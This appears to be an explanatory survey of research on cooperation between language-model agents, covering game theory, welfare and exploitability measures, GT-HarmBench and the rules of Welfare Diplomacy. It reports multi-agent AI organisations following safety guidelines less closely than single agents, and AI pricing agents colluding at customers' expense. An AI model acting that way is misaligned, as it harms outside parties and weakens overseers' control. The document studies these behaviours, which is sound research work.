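# Marketplace simulations and welfare-based Diplomacy as tests of cooperation between language-model agents

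## Games, incentives and the parts of an LLM environment

In marketplace simulations and negotiation games for language models, several AI agents interact in a software environment, each with its own goal. Each agent is a large language model (LLM), the sort of system behind a chatbot, plus software that lets it observe, send messages and act repeatedly. Researchers let the agents trade or bargain, then record what each one gained and how the group did overall. *Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023) changes the rules of Diplomacy, a board game of conquest, so that its seven powers score by holding territory with few armies. In Magentic Marketplace, agents acting for customers search for, haggle with and pay agents acting for businesses.

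Most tests of language models involve one model and one task. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) object in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that developers build and test AI systems in isolation, although those systems will soon have to deal with one another. Part of their case can be made without an experiment. Two agents can each faithfully serve a different owner and still end up in a ruinous conflict because the owners want incompatible things, and testing either agent alone would not reveal this.

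In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), groups of ten agents, all running the same model, worked together for 20 rounds in a setting where agents lost nothing by helping one another. OpenAI's o3-mini reached 50% of the best possible result, while o3, the stronger model, reached 17%. Across the eight models in the study, all from 2025, the correlation between general capability and group performance was 0.16, with public chatbot ratings used as a proxy for capability. With only eight models, the data are still consistent with a fairly strong link in either direction. But the o3 result is a reason for caution about predicting group performance from leaderboard rankings.

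Agents that behave well alone may not behave well in groups. *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) compared single agents with multi-agent organisations on 12 tasks that set business goals against safety guidelines. The organisations were more effective but followed the guidelines less closely. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) reports a similar shortfall for teams in most of its tests, with no sign that more capable models close the gap. The agents in both studies were working towards common goals, whereas agents in a market also have conflicting interests.

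### Zero-sum, common-payoff and general-sum games

In economics, a game consists of players, the actions open to each, and a payoff for each player that depends on what all of them do. In a zero-sum game, such as chess, one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss. In a common-payoff game, all players receive the same payoff. General-sum games, also called mixed-motive games, lie between these. The total payoff can grow or shrink, and the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. For example, two traders who are haggling both want a sale but disagree about the price.

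Agents with a common payoff can still fail to coordinate. Hammond and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, under which cars move right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, under which they move left. Both copies aimed to let the vehicle through. Each convention was sound on its own, but the two were incompatible. Together the copies failed in 31 of 40 simulations, while copies without the fine-tuning failed in 2 of 40.

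AI researchers long preferred zero-sum games. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) explains that in a two-player zero-sum game, each player has a strategy that guarantees a certain payoff whatever the opponent does, and a computer can find it efficiently. But the players can't learn to cooperate, because they have nothing to gain jointly. Such games are also unusual. Two players with two moves each can face 144 distinct games, counting only differences in how each player ranks the four outcomes, and the overwhelming majority contain some common interest. Adding a third player typically gives at least one pair a reason to team up.

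### The prisoner's dilemma

Suppose two trading agents, A and B, have agreed to swap goods. Each can cooperate by shipping as promised, or defect by keeping its own goods and waiting for the other's parcel. The payoffs, with A's first, are these:

| | B ships | B keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **A ships** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A keeps** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B ships its goods, A gets 3 by shipping and 5 by keeping its own. If B keeps its goods, A gets 0 by shipping and 1 by keeping. Keeping is better for A in both cases, so A doesn't have to guess what B will do. B is in the same position, so both keep their goods and each gets 1. Each would have got 3 if both had shipped.

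This is the prisoner's dilemma, named after a story about two suspects whom a prosecutor tempts to confess. The dilemma arises because the temptation payoff (5) exceeds the reward (3), the reward exceeds the punishment (1), and the punishment exceeds what the exploited cooperator gets (0). The reward must also be at least the average of the highest and lowest payoffs, here 2.5. Otherwise the players could do better by taking turns cheating each other than by exchanging honestly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* gives a version in which two people may exchange caps, and suggests that any market for mutually beneficial exchange has to overcome the dilemma or avoid it.

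Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. If A alone starts shipping, A's payoff falls from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because a player who defects alone raises their payoff from 3 to 5. Mukobi and colleagues use the concept to analyse their own game, but they concede that it considers deviations by single players, not by coalitions, and that it unrealistically assumes the players know one another's strategies.

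Moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation would be a Pareto improvement, a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off. Moving from the outcome where A cheats B (5 and 0) to honest exchange (3 and 3) would not be one, because A loses 2, even though the total rises from 5 to 6. Having no Pareto improvement available is therefore a weak test of a good outcome, since the outcome where A cheats B passes it. This is one reason researchers also compute social welfare, a score for how well a stated group fares.

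A social dilemma is a situation in which each player gains by defecting, but all are worse off if all defect. It can involve many players, such as farmers who each put one more cow on a common pasture. Repeating the game can reduce the incentive to defect. Suppose A and B will meet ten times, and B responds to one theft by never shipping again. If A cheats in the first round, A gets 5, then 1 in each of the nine remaining rounds, for a total of 14. Steady exchange would give A 30. A still has an incentive to cheat in the last round, because B cannot punish it afterward.

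In a bargaining problem, the players agree that a deal is better than no deal but disagree about which deal to make. Suppose a court now enforces contracts, so that cheating is impossible, and A and B can sign one of two. The first gives A 4 and B 2, the second gives A 2 and B 4, and each gets 1 if they sign neither. Neither contract is a Pareto improvement on the other. If each player holds out for its favourite, both get 1, even though neither has been dishonest. Mukobi and colleagues want a test of cooperation to include such problems so that it can measure whether agents can find a compromise and what happens to them when they can't.

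### One turn of an environment

An LLM environment converts a payoff table into a setting in which agents can act. One turn of the swap between A and B could run as follows.

1. The software holds a state: who owns which goods and how much money, and what has happened so far.
2. Each agent receives a private observation. A sees its own stock and the lowest price its owner will accept, and sees neither of these for B.
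3. The agents exchange messages. A proposes a swap and B promises to ship on receipt. In most games of this sort a promise binds nobody.
4. Each agent submits an action, to ship or to keep.
5. The software applies the actions and updates the state. If A shipped and B did not, B now holds both lots of goods.
6. Each agent receives its payoff, here 0 for A and 5 for B, and the next turn starts from the new state.

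The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) formally states how multi-agent tests differ from single-agent ones. With one agent, the next state depends only on the present state and that agent's action. With several, each agent *i* has its own decision rule and its own payoff *Rᵢ*(*s*, *a*), where *s* is the state and *a* is the list of all agents' actions. Because A's payoff depends partly on B's action, A cannot work out what shipping is worth without a view about what B will do.

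The designer's rules shape every step. They include which actions agents may take, what information they can see, how disputes end and the penalties for violations (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026, *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*). Changing one of these rules can create a different game. For example, holding both parcels until both have arrived would remove the dilemma, because neither agent could take the other's goods and keep its own.

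The harness is the set of prompts, tools, memory and software through which the model acts in the environment. In Welfare Diplomacy, the harness supplies the rules, summaries of earlier messages, the orders of the last three turns and the current board. The model then writes private reasoning, orders and messages to the other players, in that sequence. It sees an old promise only if a summary includes it, so an agent that breaks its word may be treacherous, or its harness may have left the promise out. *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that an agent's behaviour comes from a model embedded in memory, planning, tools and a setting. A score showing that "GPT-4 cooperates" therefore describes GPT-4 in combination with these other parts.

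Each agent acts for a principal, which is a person or firm. Dafoe and colleagues distinguish "vertical" problems, where a machine must do what its one principal wants, from "horizontal" ones, where several principals' preferences all count. Lee and colleagues contrast planner, executor and reviewer agents that write code together for a shared purpose with a profit-seeking agent in a market, which pursues its own objective whatever the platform's operator intends. Solving the vertical problem does not solve the horizontal one. If A and B are perfectly loyal and each maximises its principal's payoff in a single swap, both principals get 1.

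### Ability, disposition and outcome

"Cooperative" can describe what an agent can do, what it tends to do, or how things turned out. Ability covers skills such as understanding what others want, communicating, and making commitments that others can believe. Dafoe and colleagues also include building institutions, from informal norms to legal systems. Disposition is the tendency to use those skills for joint gain, which may come from disliking unequal results or caring about later rewards. The outcome is the final payoffs, which are the easiest of the three to measure.

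One outcome can have several causes. For example, one agent might always ship, while another ships until its partner cheats and then stops. In self-play, a test in which copies of one model fill every role, both agents earn 3 a round and nobody can tell them apart. Against a partner that always keeps its goods, the first agent earns 0 every round, while the second earns 0 in the first round and 1 in each round after that.

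Current models behave much like this. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) used a game in which group members contribute individually to reduce the risk of a loss to the whole group. Most models contributed roughly their fair share at every level of risk, including zero, when there was no loss to prevent. Several of them ranked the two choices correctly when asked in separate calls, and changed the ranking as the risk changed, but still contributed the same amount in the game. Telling the models that only their own payoff mattered eliminated most of the pointless contributions, but only GPT-5.6 Luna then contributed little at low risk and its fair share at high risk. A high group score in such a game could therefore come from habitual generosity that would not last against an exploiter.

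Low scores are ambiguous too. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes agents across several benchmarks that could reason about self-interest but coordinated too poorly to profit from it. In *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026), models that followed instructions better did better in teams, independently of how cooperative they were, so a group may do badly because its members misread the task.

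Researchers can distinguish between these explanations by changing the partners as well as the setting, as *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) does. They can also examine the whole record of actions and messages, which *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) treats as the proper unit of evaluation for a multi-agent system. Both methods take more work than averaging final payoffs over self-play.

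### Cooperation and collusion

The same payoff table can describe two shops, A and B, that sell the same thing. Cooperating means keeping the price high, and defecting means undercutting. If both keep the price high, each earns 3, and if both undercut, each earns 1. If only one undercuts, it takes the customers and earns 5. Mutual cooperation is still the better outcome for the shops, but their customers pay higher prices, and the table doesn't include that loss.

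Collusion is cooperation within a group at the expense of people outside it. Hammond and colleagues note that the term has no universal definition, though it generally implies secrecy, and that lawyers and economists distinguish explicit collusion, where the parties communicate, from tacit collusion, where they don't. This distinction may blur with AI agents, and intent may be hard to establish, since a pricing system can learn that high prices are profitable without anyone intending it to collude. Mukobi and colleagues classify cooperation by who benefits. They call it "global" when it includes all the players, so an alliance of two powers to carve up a third does not qualify. This definition is too narrow for a market in which the buyers are not players, because it leaves them out. Deciding whether high joint profits count as success therefore requires first listing everyone the agents'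 choices affect.

A repeated prisoner's dilemma has the same four payoffs in every round. In a sequential economic setting, the payoffs change because what an agent ships, spends or promises now affects the stocks, money, prices, relationships or options that it and others have later. For example, if agent B keeps agent A's goods in the first round, A may have nothing left to ship in the second.

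## Measuring welfare, fairness and stable cooperation

A game between agents ends with a payoff for each player. Researchers combine these payoffs into a single number to compare groups of agents. Several formulas exist for this, and they can rank the same two outcomes differently. None of them measures what would have happened if one of the agents had started to cheat.

### Formulas for welfare and inequality

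Suppose *n* players receive payoffs *u*₁ to *uₙ*, with mean *ū*. The table applies five measures to two outcomes of a two-player game. In the first outcome each player gets 4, and in the second the first player gets 7 and the second player gets 1.

| Measure | Formula | (4, 4) | (7, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian welfare | Σ *uᵢ* | 8 | 8 |
| Rawlsian welfare | min *uᵢ* | 4 | 1 |
| Nash welfare | ∏ (*uᵢ* − *dᵢ*) | 16 | 7 |
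| Root Nash welfare | *n*th root of Nash welfare | 4 | 2.65 |
| Gini coefficient | Σᵢ Σⱼ abs(*uᵢ* − *uⱼ*) / (2*n*²*ū*) | 0 | 0.375 |

Utilitarian welfare is the sum of the payoffs, so the two outcomes score the same. Rawlsian welfare, named after the philosopher John Rawls, is the payoff of the worst-off player. Nash welfare, named after the mathematician John Nash, is based on the product of the players' gains over a reference point *dᵢ*, here zero. For a fixed sum, a product is largest when its factors are equal, so (4, 4) scores higher. A less equal outcome can still have higher Nash welfare if its total is large enough. For example, (10, 2), with a product of 20, scores higher than (4, 4) on Nash welfare but lower on Rawlsian welfare. Taking the root of the product puts the score back on the scale of one player's payoff.

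The Gini coefficient adds up the absolute differences between every pair of players, counting each pair in both directions, and divides by 2*n*²*ū*, where *n* is the number of players and *ū* is their mean payoff. For payoffs of (7, 1), this gives 12/32, or 0.375. The coefficient ranges from 0 for perfect equality to (*n* − 1)/*n* when one player has everything, which is 0.5 for two players. Because it measures only inequality, two agents who ruin each other and end with 1 each have the same Gini of 0 as two agents with 4 each, so it needs to be reported alongside a welfare measure.

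A raw welfare total is hard to interpret without knowing what totals were possible. Efficiency can be measured as (*W* − *W*base) / (*W*opt − *W*base), where *W* is the welfare the agents reached, *W*base is the baseline and *W*opt is the optimum. In the swap between A and B from the previous section, the total is 6 if both ship, 5 if one cheats and 2 if both cheat. With mutual cheating as the baseline, efficiency is 75% if one cheats and 0% if both do. Dividing by the optimum alone gives 83% and 33%, which makes both failures look less severe.

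The optimum can also account for delay. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) measures the share of the best possible trading surplus that buyer and seller agents realise, first ignoring delay and then discounting the surplus for each round of negotiation. If each round reduces the remaining value by a tenth, agents who find the best deal after two rounds of delay score 100% on the first measure and 81% on the second.

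### Reference points, units and the people counted

Nash welfare depends heavily on the reference point, which is meant to be what each player gets without a deal. If the first player in the table could earn 3 elsewhere, the gains become (1, 4) and (4, 1), and the two outcomes tie. If that player could earn 3.5 elsewhere, the unequal outcome scores higher, 3.5 to 2.

Researchers have set this reference point in different ways. Mukobi and colleagues use zero for every player in Welfare Diplomacy. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses each player's lowest payoff in the game. In the swap, that lowest payoff is 0, so the outcome where A cheats B has a Nash welfare of 5 × 0 = 0, below the 1 × 1 = 1 of mutual cheating. Adding the payoffs instead reverses this ranking. In a real market, the natural reference point would be a trader's next-best offer, which researchers often can't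 observe.

Nash welfare, the product of the players' gains over a reference point, can rank losses above gains. It is 12 for two players who lose 3 and 4, but 9 for two players who gain 3 each. Mukobi and colleagues therefore require every gain to be zero or more. Even then, if one player in a seven-player game gains nothing, the product is zero whatever the other six gain. They also want a welfare function to rise with every Pareto improvement, and the product doesn't rise if one of those six gains more while the first player still gains nothing. The minimum also fails this requirement, since it stays at 4 when payoffs of (4, 4) become (7, 4). Negative payoffs are a problem for the Gini coefficient too. For (5, −1) it is 0.75, although its maximum for two players with nonnegative payoffs is 0.5.

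Players' payoffs may also not share a unit. If the first player's payoffs in the table are multiplied by ten, the sums become 44 and 71, so the unequal outcome has the higher total. Nash welfare becomes 160 and 70, but its ranking stays the same because rescaling one player's gains multiplies every product by the same factor. In a market, money is a common unit, though a dollar saved may matter more to a poor customer than to a rich one.

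Whom we count can matter more than which formula we use. The two shops from the previous section earn 3 each at high prices and 1 each at low ones. Suppose their customers together gain 2 at high prices and 8 at low ones. The total gain is then larger at high prices if we count only the shops (6 against 2), but larger at low prices if we count everyone (10 against 8). Magentic Marketplace focuses on customers and measures what they gain after paying.

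### Exploitability

The agent that always ships and the one that ships until its partner cheats both achieve the best possible group result in self-play, earning 30 per player over ten rounds of the swap.

If a purely self-interested agent replaces one player, it can keep its goods every round against the unconditional shipper and earn 50, a gain of 20, while the shipper falls from 30 to 0. Against the agent that retaliates, the best it can do is ship nine times and cheat in the last round, which earns it 32, a gain of only 2.

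Exploitability is the most a player can gain by changing strategy while the other players keep theirs. For player *i*, it is the largest value of *uᵢ*(*π′ᵢ*, *π*₋*ᵢ*) − *uᵢ*(*π*), where *π* is the set of strategies under test, *π*₋*ᵢ* is the other players' strategies in that set, and *π′ᵢ* is any strategy that *i* might switch to. If it is zero for every player, the strategies form a Nash equilibrium. Agents can achieve high welfare in self-play and still be highly exploitable, because nobody cheats in self-play and so an agent's response to cheating never affects its score. Mukobi and colleagues found this combination in Welfare Diplomacy, where agents disarmed together but kept attributing peaceful motives to players who had begun to attack.

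Players can also deviate as a group. Mukobi and colleagues test a collection 𝒞ᵏ of coalitions with *k* members each, where *k* is one or two. For a member *i* of coalition *C*, let

*gᵢ*(*C*) = *uᵢ*(members of *C* exploit, everyone else plays *π*) − *uᵢ*(everyone plays *π*).

The exploitability score is then

*E*(*π*, 𝒞ᵏ) = max over *C* in 𝒞ᵏ of [ min over *i* in *C* of *gᵢ*(*C*) ].

The formula finds the smallest gain within each coalition, because a member who loses has no reason to join, and then takes the largest of these values. Suppose three pairs of exploiters gain (5, 1), (3, 2) and (8, −1). Their smallest gains are 1, 2 and −1, so *E* is 2. The score is positive only if some tested coalition benefits all its members.

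The formula for the exploiter scores in Welfare Diplomacy leaves out the victims' losses, so the scores don't measure damage. Pairs of exploiters conquered more of the map than single exploiters but scored lower, because they had to share the territory and the formula counts the less successful member.

Testing a limited set of deviations gives only a lower bound on how much an agent could gain by deviating, since an untested strategy might gain more. *Approximate exploitability* (2020) explains that computing the best deviation is intractable in large games, and instead trains an opponent by reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards by trial and error. The amount of training the opponent needs is a second sign of how robust an agent is. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) applies the same idea to Solly, an agent that plays the bluffing game Liar's Poker. Trained opponents won about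 1.0 per round against an early version of Solly. Later versions were harder to exploit, but a better opponent might still find weaknesses that the trained opponents missed.

The attacker's strength matters a good deal in tests of language models. Mukobi and colleagues first tried prompting models to exploit the others, but this worked much less well than a strategy trained by reinforcement learning. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), a small model, Qwen-2.5-7B, learned to exploit the much larger GPT-OSS-120B, which stayed fixed during training. Another trained agent did the same to GPT-5 nano. But when researchers trained an agent against a model that had learned to reciprocate, cooperating with cooperators and punishing defectors, the new agent learned to cooperate because that earned the most reward. A test that used only prompted attackers could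 have missed this difference between the reciprocating model and the ones that were exploited.

### Utilitarian accuracy in GT-HarmBench

GT-HarmBench applies these ideas to a large set of one-shot dilemmas. Cobben and colleagues started with 1,612 entries in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of ways AI could cause harm. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 classified 604 of them as involving strategic interaction and matched each to about three simple two-player games that might fit it. It then wrote a story with payoffs between −10 and 10 for each of the 1,816 pairs of risk and game. It also graded the stories for realism and game structure, which left 1,535. In one, two defence ministers each decide whether to limit autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment.

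A model reads each story twice, once from each side, and recommends one of two actions each time. It doesn't see its answer for the other side. Utilitarian accuracy is the share of stories in which the two answers together produce the highest total payoff:

accuracy = (1/*n*) Σ 1[*W*(*sᵢ*) = *W*(*sᵢ*\*)].

Here *n* is the number of stories, *sᵢ* is the outcome in story *i*, *sᵢ*\* is an outcome with the highest total, and the bracket counts 1 if the two totals are equal and 0 otherwise. An unreadable answer counts as a failure. The measure is a hit rate, so it gives no partial credit. In the swap between A and B, one-sided cheating (a total of 5) and mutual cheating (a total of 2) would both score 0.

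| Game | The players' problem | Stories | Average accuracy | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Each gains by defecting, whatever the other does | 490 | 47% | Grok 4.1 Fast 2%, Claude 4.5 Opus 98% |
| Chicken | Each wants the other to yield, and a clash is worst for both | 379 | 77% | Qwen3 8B 36%, Claude 4.5 Opus 92% |
| Stag hunt | A joint risk pays best, but taking it alone pays worst | 317 | 57% | Grok 4.1 Fast 20%, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3 8B 85% |
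| Coordination | Any matching choice is equally good | 180 | 80% | Qwen3 30B 50%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro 92% |
| Battle of the sexes | Both want to match, but each prefers a different option | 141 | 47% | GPT-5 Nano 23%, Claude 4.5 Opus 68% |
| No conflict | One choice is best for both | 28 | 100% | Two models 96%, the rest 100% |

Across all the stories, the 15 models averaged 61%. Claude 4.5 Opus did best, with 87%, and Qwen3 30B did worst, with 33%. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the ranking may not hold for newer ones.

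The models averaged 47% success in both games, which was well above chance in the prisoner's dilemma but roughly at chance in battle of the sexes. If each side chose by coin toss, they would succeed 25% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma, where one of the four outcomes counts as a success, and 50% of the time in battle of the sexes, where two do. Success rates in the prisoner's dilemma also varied enormously between models.

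A model can score well without understanding the game. Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, scored 72% overall, against 63% for GPT-5.2. Yet in a separate test of identifying the type of game, Llama was right 11% of the time and GPT-5.2 was right 96% of the time. The small model may simply favour cooperative-sounding answers.

The wording of the stories also matters a lot. When Cobben and colleagues removed them and showed only the payoffs, Claude 4.5 Opus went from 98% cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma to none. *CoopEval* (2026), which tests models on social dilemmas without such stories, likewise reports that all its models consistently defected unless the researchers added a mechanism to support cooperation. The 47% therefore describes advice about emotionally loaded situations, and would poorly predict how the same models would trade when the prompt lists prices and profits.

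GPT-5.1 invented the payoffs, so Cobben and colleagues tested whether the results depended on its choice of numbers. They redrew the numbers 1,000 times for each story while keeping each player's ranking of the outcomes and, in the prisoner's dilemma, keeping mutual cooperation's total the highest. The best outcome changed only in chicken, in 67% of draws. Average scores fell by 8 points, but the ranking of models barely changed. The best outcomes were also the same under utilitarian, Rawlsian and Nash welfare in 90% of the stories, and all the exceptions were in chicken. The three measures agree this often because the games are symmetric and have only two players and two actions, so the same agreement shouldn't be expected in a market with unequal traders.

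Cobben and colleagues also tested five kinds of help, such as a contract or a mediator, by describing them in sentences added to the stories. The mediator raised accuracy the most, by 31 points. But in the added text, a respected mediator recommends the cooperative action, so part of the gain may come from models doing what the prompt suggests. In the game of chicken, some of the help made outcomes worse. When told that the other side had signed a contract to yield, models often did not yield themselves, and clashes rose from 6% to 38% of cases.

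### Self-play, mixed populations and unfamiliar partners

Self-play takes little compute and produces one score per model, but real markets will mix models from different companies. Cobben and colleagues estimated the effect of mixing by pairing one model's answers for the first role with another's for the second. Average accuracy fell from 63% to 57%. The self-play figure is a little higher here because the comparison leaves out unreadable answers. In the prisoner's dilemma, average accuracy fell by 13 points, and Claude 4.5 Opus's fell by 44.

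Models that did better in self-play lost more when mixed with other models, with a correlation of −0.98. Much of this follows arithmetically, because a model that nearly always cooperates can reach mutual cooperation with a different model only as often as that model cooperates, while a model that usually defects already does so poorly in self-play that its results can't fall much further. Claude 4.5 Opus was still the best partner for 12 of the 15 models.

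Mixing models can also help. It raised accuracy in battle of the sexes by 6 points, because two copies of a model tend to choose their own preferred options at the same time. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) finds a similar pattern when models have information that they are playing against copies of themselves. This information helps when both must make the same choice, but it can hurt when they must take different roles, because they reason identically and have no way to decide who does what. Self-play can therefore understate cooperation as well as overstate it.

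The models in GT-HarmBench never see what their partners do, so they can't react. When models can react, one bad partner can do more harm. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) describes larger models that cooperated 100% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma with copies of themselves and with one another. When paired with a small model that defected, each of them ended up in mutual defection. The larger models were not easy to exploit, but their perfect self-play scores didn't show that a single defecting partner could end their cooperation.

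The way a simulation groups models can also determine whether the same models appear to succeed or fail at cooperating. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* used results from its group-risk game to simulate populations in which models that earn more gradually replace the others. When the population was a single table of six players and the risk was 50%, Qwen3-235B grew to more than 95% of the population, and groups met their shared target 28% of the time. With 30 players mixed at random across many tables, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite grew to more than 99%, and groups met the target every time. A likely reason is that a player who contributes little always keeps more than the others at the same table, but does worse than players at tables where everyone contributes.

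Unfamiliar partners may also disagree about which choice is obvious. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, measured this with a coordination index, the probability that two players drawn at random made the same choice. If *mⱼ* of *n* players choose option *j*, the index is Σ *mⱼ*(*mⱼ* − 1) / (*n*(*n* − 1)). For ten players who split seven to three, it is 48/90, or about 0.53.

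Models from the same family coordinated better than mixed groups because their answers were less varied. On questions from an earlier experiment in Amsterdam, the models were competitive with human participants when the task was to coordinate, but on a second set from Nottingham the humans were clearly better. More reasoning didn't help the models and sometimes made them worse. Asking them to choose the option most culturally relevant to humans brought them level with the human groups or above them.

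### Variance and small samples

Language models can give different answers to the same prompt, so a single run may mislead. Cobben and colleagues reran 13 models five times on 278 stories. Each model's overall accuracy varied by only about 1.6 points (one standard deviation), but results for single games varied more. GPT-5.2's results in the prisoner's dilemma, for example, varied by 8 points. The overall scores are therefore fairly stable for this set of stories. But one model wrote all the stories, and the reruns don't show whether another writer's stories would give the same results.

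Long games are much harder to repeat. Mukobi and colleagues ran only five games per condition because most games used more than three million tokens, the small chunks of text that models process. The seven players' results in each game depend on one another, so five games provide five independent observations rather than 35. If a group succeeds in all five games, the usual 95% confidence interval for its true success rate still extends down to 48%. With ten successes in ten games, it extends down to 69%.

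The exploitability scores are based on even less data. Mukobi and colleagues ran one game for each set of exploiters and warn that their confidence intervals understate the uncertainty. Taking the maximum over several coalitions also biases the score upward, because it tends to select a coalition that got lucky. A score based on single games can therefore exceed the true exploitability, even though testing only a few deviations biases it downward.

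Nash welfare also depends on when payoffs are averaged. Suppose two games end with payoffs of (7, 1) and (1, 7). Averaging each player's payoffs first gives (4, 4) and a root Nash welfare of 4. Computing root Nash welfare for each game and then averaging gives 2.65. The first method ignores inequality within a game if it evens out across games, while the second penalises it. The second method is closer to what traders experience in an economy where a trader who loses the first round may have nothing left for the next.

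## The rules of Welfare Diplomacy and its cooperative equilibria

Mukobi and colleagues created Welfare Diplomacy by changing three rules of the board game Diplomacy. A player who loses territory in one year earns less in every later year, so a single betrayal can affect the rest of the game. The researchers also proved that, on a much simplified board, self-interested players can disarm together and stay disarmed.

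### Standard Diplomacy

In Diplomacy, which Allan Calhamer published in 1959, seven players each lead a European power on the eve of the First World War: Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia or Turkey. The map has 34 supply centres, places such as Vienna and Rome that can each support one army or fleet. Russia starts with four and the other powers with three each, which leaves 12 neutral.

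Each year has a Spring and a Fall turn. The players first negotiate, usually in private, and then write orders for their units. All orders take effect at the same time, and promises aren't binding. The game uses no dice. A unit can't enter a province that another unit occupies unless a third unit supports the attack, and if two equally strong units try to enter the same empty province, neither gets in. Players therefore need allies to make progress, and an ally can betray them by writing a different order from the one it promised.

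Centres change hands only after the Fall turn. In Winter, players who have gained centres may build new units in their vacant home centres, and players who have lost centres must remove units. The first player to own 18 centres wins, though the survivors can also agree to share a draw. The publisher Renegade Game Studios' rulebook also allows a turn limit, but the player with the most centres at that point still wins.

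Researchers still use standard Diplomacy to test language models. *Democratizing Diplomacy*, by Duffy, Paech and colleagues, presents a harness that lets any off-the-shelf model play the game with full negotiation.

### Welfare Points and the cost of an army

Welfare Diplomacy keeps the map, the units and the orders, and makes three changes.

1. After each Winter, every player receives Welfare Points equal to its number of centres minus its number of units.
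2. The game ends after a fixed number of years, not when somebody reaches 18 centres.
3. Each player tries to maximise its own points, and there is no single winner.

Players may keep fewer units than their centres could support, and they never lose points they have earned. A power that holds five centres for ten years earns 50 points if it has no units. With three units it earns 2 points a year, or 20 in total, and with five units it earns nothing.

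The players' combined points for a year equal the number of centres they own minus the number of units they have on the board. Taking a neutral centre adds one point a year to this total, while taking another player's centre only transfers a point. The maximum is 34 points a year, when the players own every centre and have no units. As a benchmark, Mukobi and colleagues programmed players to divide up the neutral centres in the first year and then disband all their units. Six of the powers end up with five centres each, worth 50 points over ten years, and Italy with four, worth 40.

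A power without units can easily lose its centres. Suppose that all the powers have disarmed, and that Germany builds one army in the Winter of year 5, which lowers its score by a point. In year 6 the army moves into an empty French centre, and Germany disbands it the following Winter. Germany then earns an extra point in each of years 6 to 10, for a net gain of 4, while France loses 5. France can't prevent the first loss, because it sees the German army only after Winter and can't build one of its own until the next. It could keep a few units, giving up one point a year for each. Otherwise its safety depends on Germany expecting to lose more than 4 points to retaliation.

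The prompt for the language models describes much of this trade-off: a power needs some military strength to enforce agreements and defend itself, but might do well to disband units if it has strong peaceful alliances. A model that disarms may therefore not have worked out the advantages for itself.

### Three criteria for a test of cooperation

Mukobi and colleagues want a test in which all players can gain by working together and it is rational for each of them to do so. Formally, some Nash equilibria of the game should be Pareto improvements on others. Reaching the better equilibria should take considerable cooperative skill, and skilled play should depend more on cooperating with everyone than on betraying other players or ganging up on them. Finally, the game should contain bargaining problems, in which players disagree about which deal to make.

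Standard Diplomacy fails on all three counts. It is zero-sum, so every outcome is Pareto-efficient. Two players can help each other only at the expense of the other five, which gives a skilled player good reason to spend much of the game deceiving people. A bargaining problem can arise among some of the players but not among all seven, because no agreement would make them all better off.

A different scoring rule wouldn't necessarily help. The website webDiplomacy has one that divides a fixed pot among the survivors in proportion to the square of the number of centres they hold. Players with 16, 12 and 6 centres would get about 59%, 33% and 8% of the pot. This rewards players for finishing second, but the game is still zero-sum.

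A more serious alternative is to end the game after a fixed number of years and pay each player the square root of its number of centres. A player with five centres would then lose 0.24 points if it lost one but gain only 0.21 if it took a sixth, so an even fight isn't worth the risk. Mukobi and colleagues expect that players would take the neutral centres and then stand still. They rejected this rule because it would make peace too easy. The players would keep their armies and wouldn't have to trust anyone, whereas in Welfare Diplomacy they have to agree on how to give up the units that protect them.

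### Disarming together on a toy board

The full map is too complicated for a proof of this kind, so Mukobi and colleagues analysed a toy board. Each player has one home centre with one unit in it. Next to each home centre is a neutral centre, and all the neutral centres border one another. The game lasts *T* years, and the players follow this plan:

1. In the first year, each player claims the neutral centre next to its home.
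2. Nobody moves again until year *k*.
3. In the Winter of year *k*, everyone disbands all their units.
4. If a player deviates, the others take enough of its centres to make sure it doesn't profit.

Each player has two centres throughout. It earns 1 point a year while it has a unit and 2 points a year from year *k* onward, so its total is

(*k* − 1) + 2(*T* − *k* + 1) = 2*T* − *k* + 1.

In a ten-year game, players who disarm in the first year earn 20 points each. They earn 16 if they wait until year 5 and 11 if they wait until year 10. Mukobi and colleagues write in their main text that players who wait until the last Winter can score only then, but under the payoffs in their proof, these players also earn a point in every earlier year.

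By the theorem, the plan is a Nash equilibrium for every *k* from 1 to *T* except *T* − 2, provided there are at least six players. Disarming a year earlier always gives every player one more point, so some equilibria are Pareto improvements on others, as required.

Waiting until the final Winter to disband is the easiest plan to sustain. While everyone has a unit in their neutral centre, a player acting alone can't take anything, because nobody supports its attack. It can only disband early, which earns it one extra point that year. In the following year, two of the other players can occupy both its centres, which cancels the gain and leaves it worse off from then on. Three players are enough for this result.

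Disarming earlier is more profitable but harder to enforce. Once the others have disbanded, a player that has kept its unit can take their empty centres, and no single victim can stop it, so the others have to rebuild and act together. In the proof, they move their units back to their neutral centres, disrupt the deviator's attacks and block its units in home centres where they can do no more harm. They can then capture its remaining centres.

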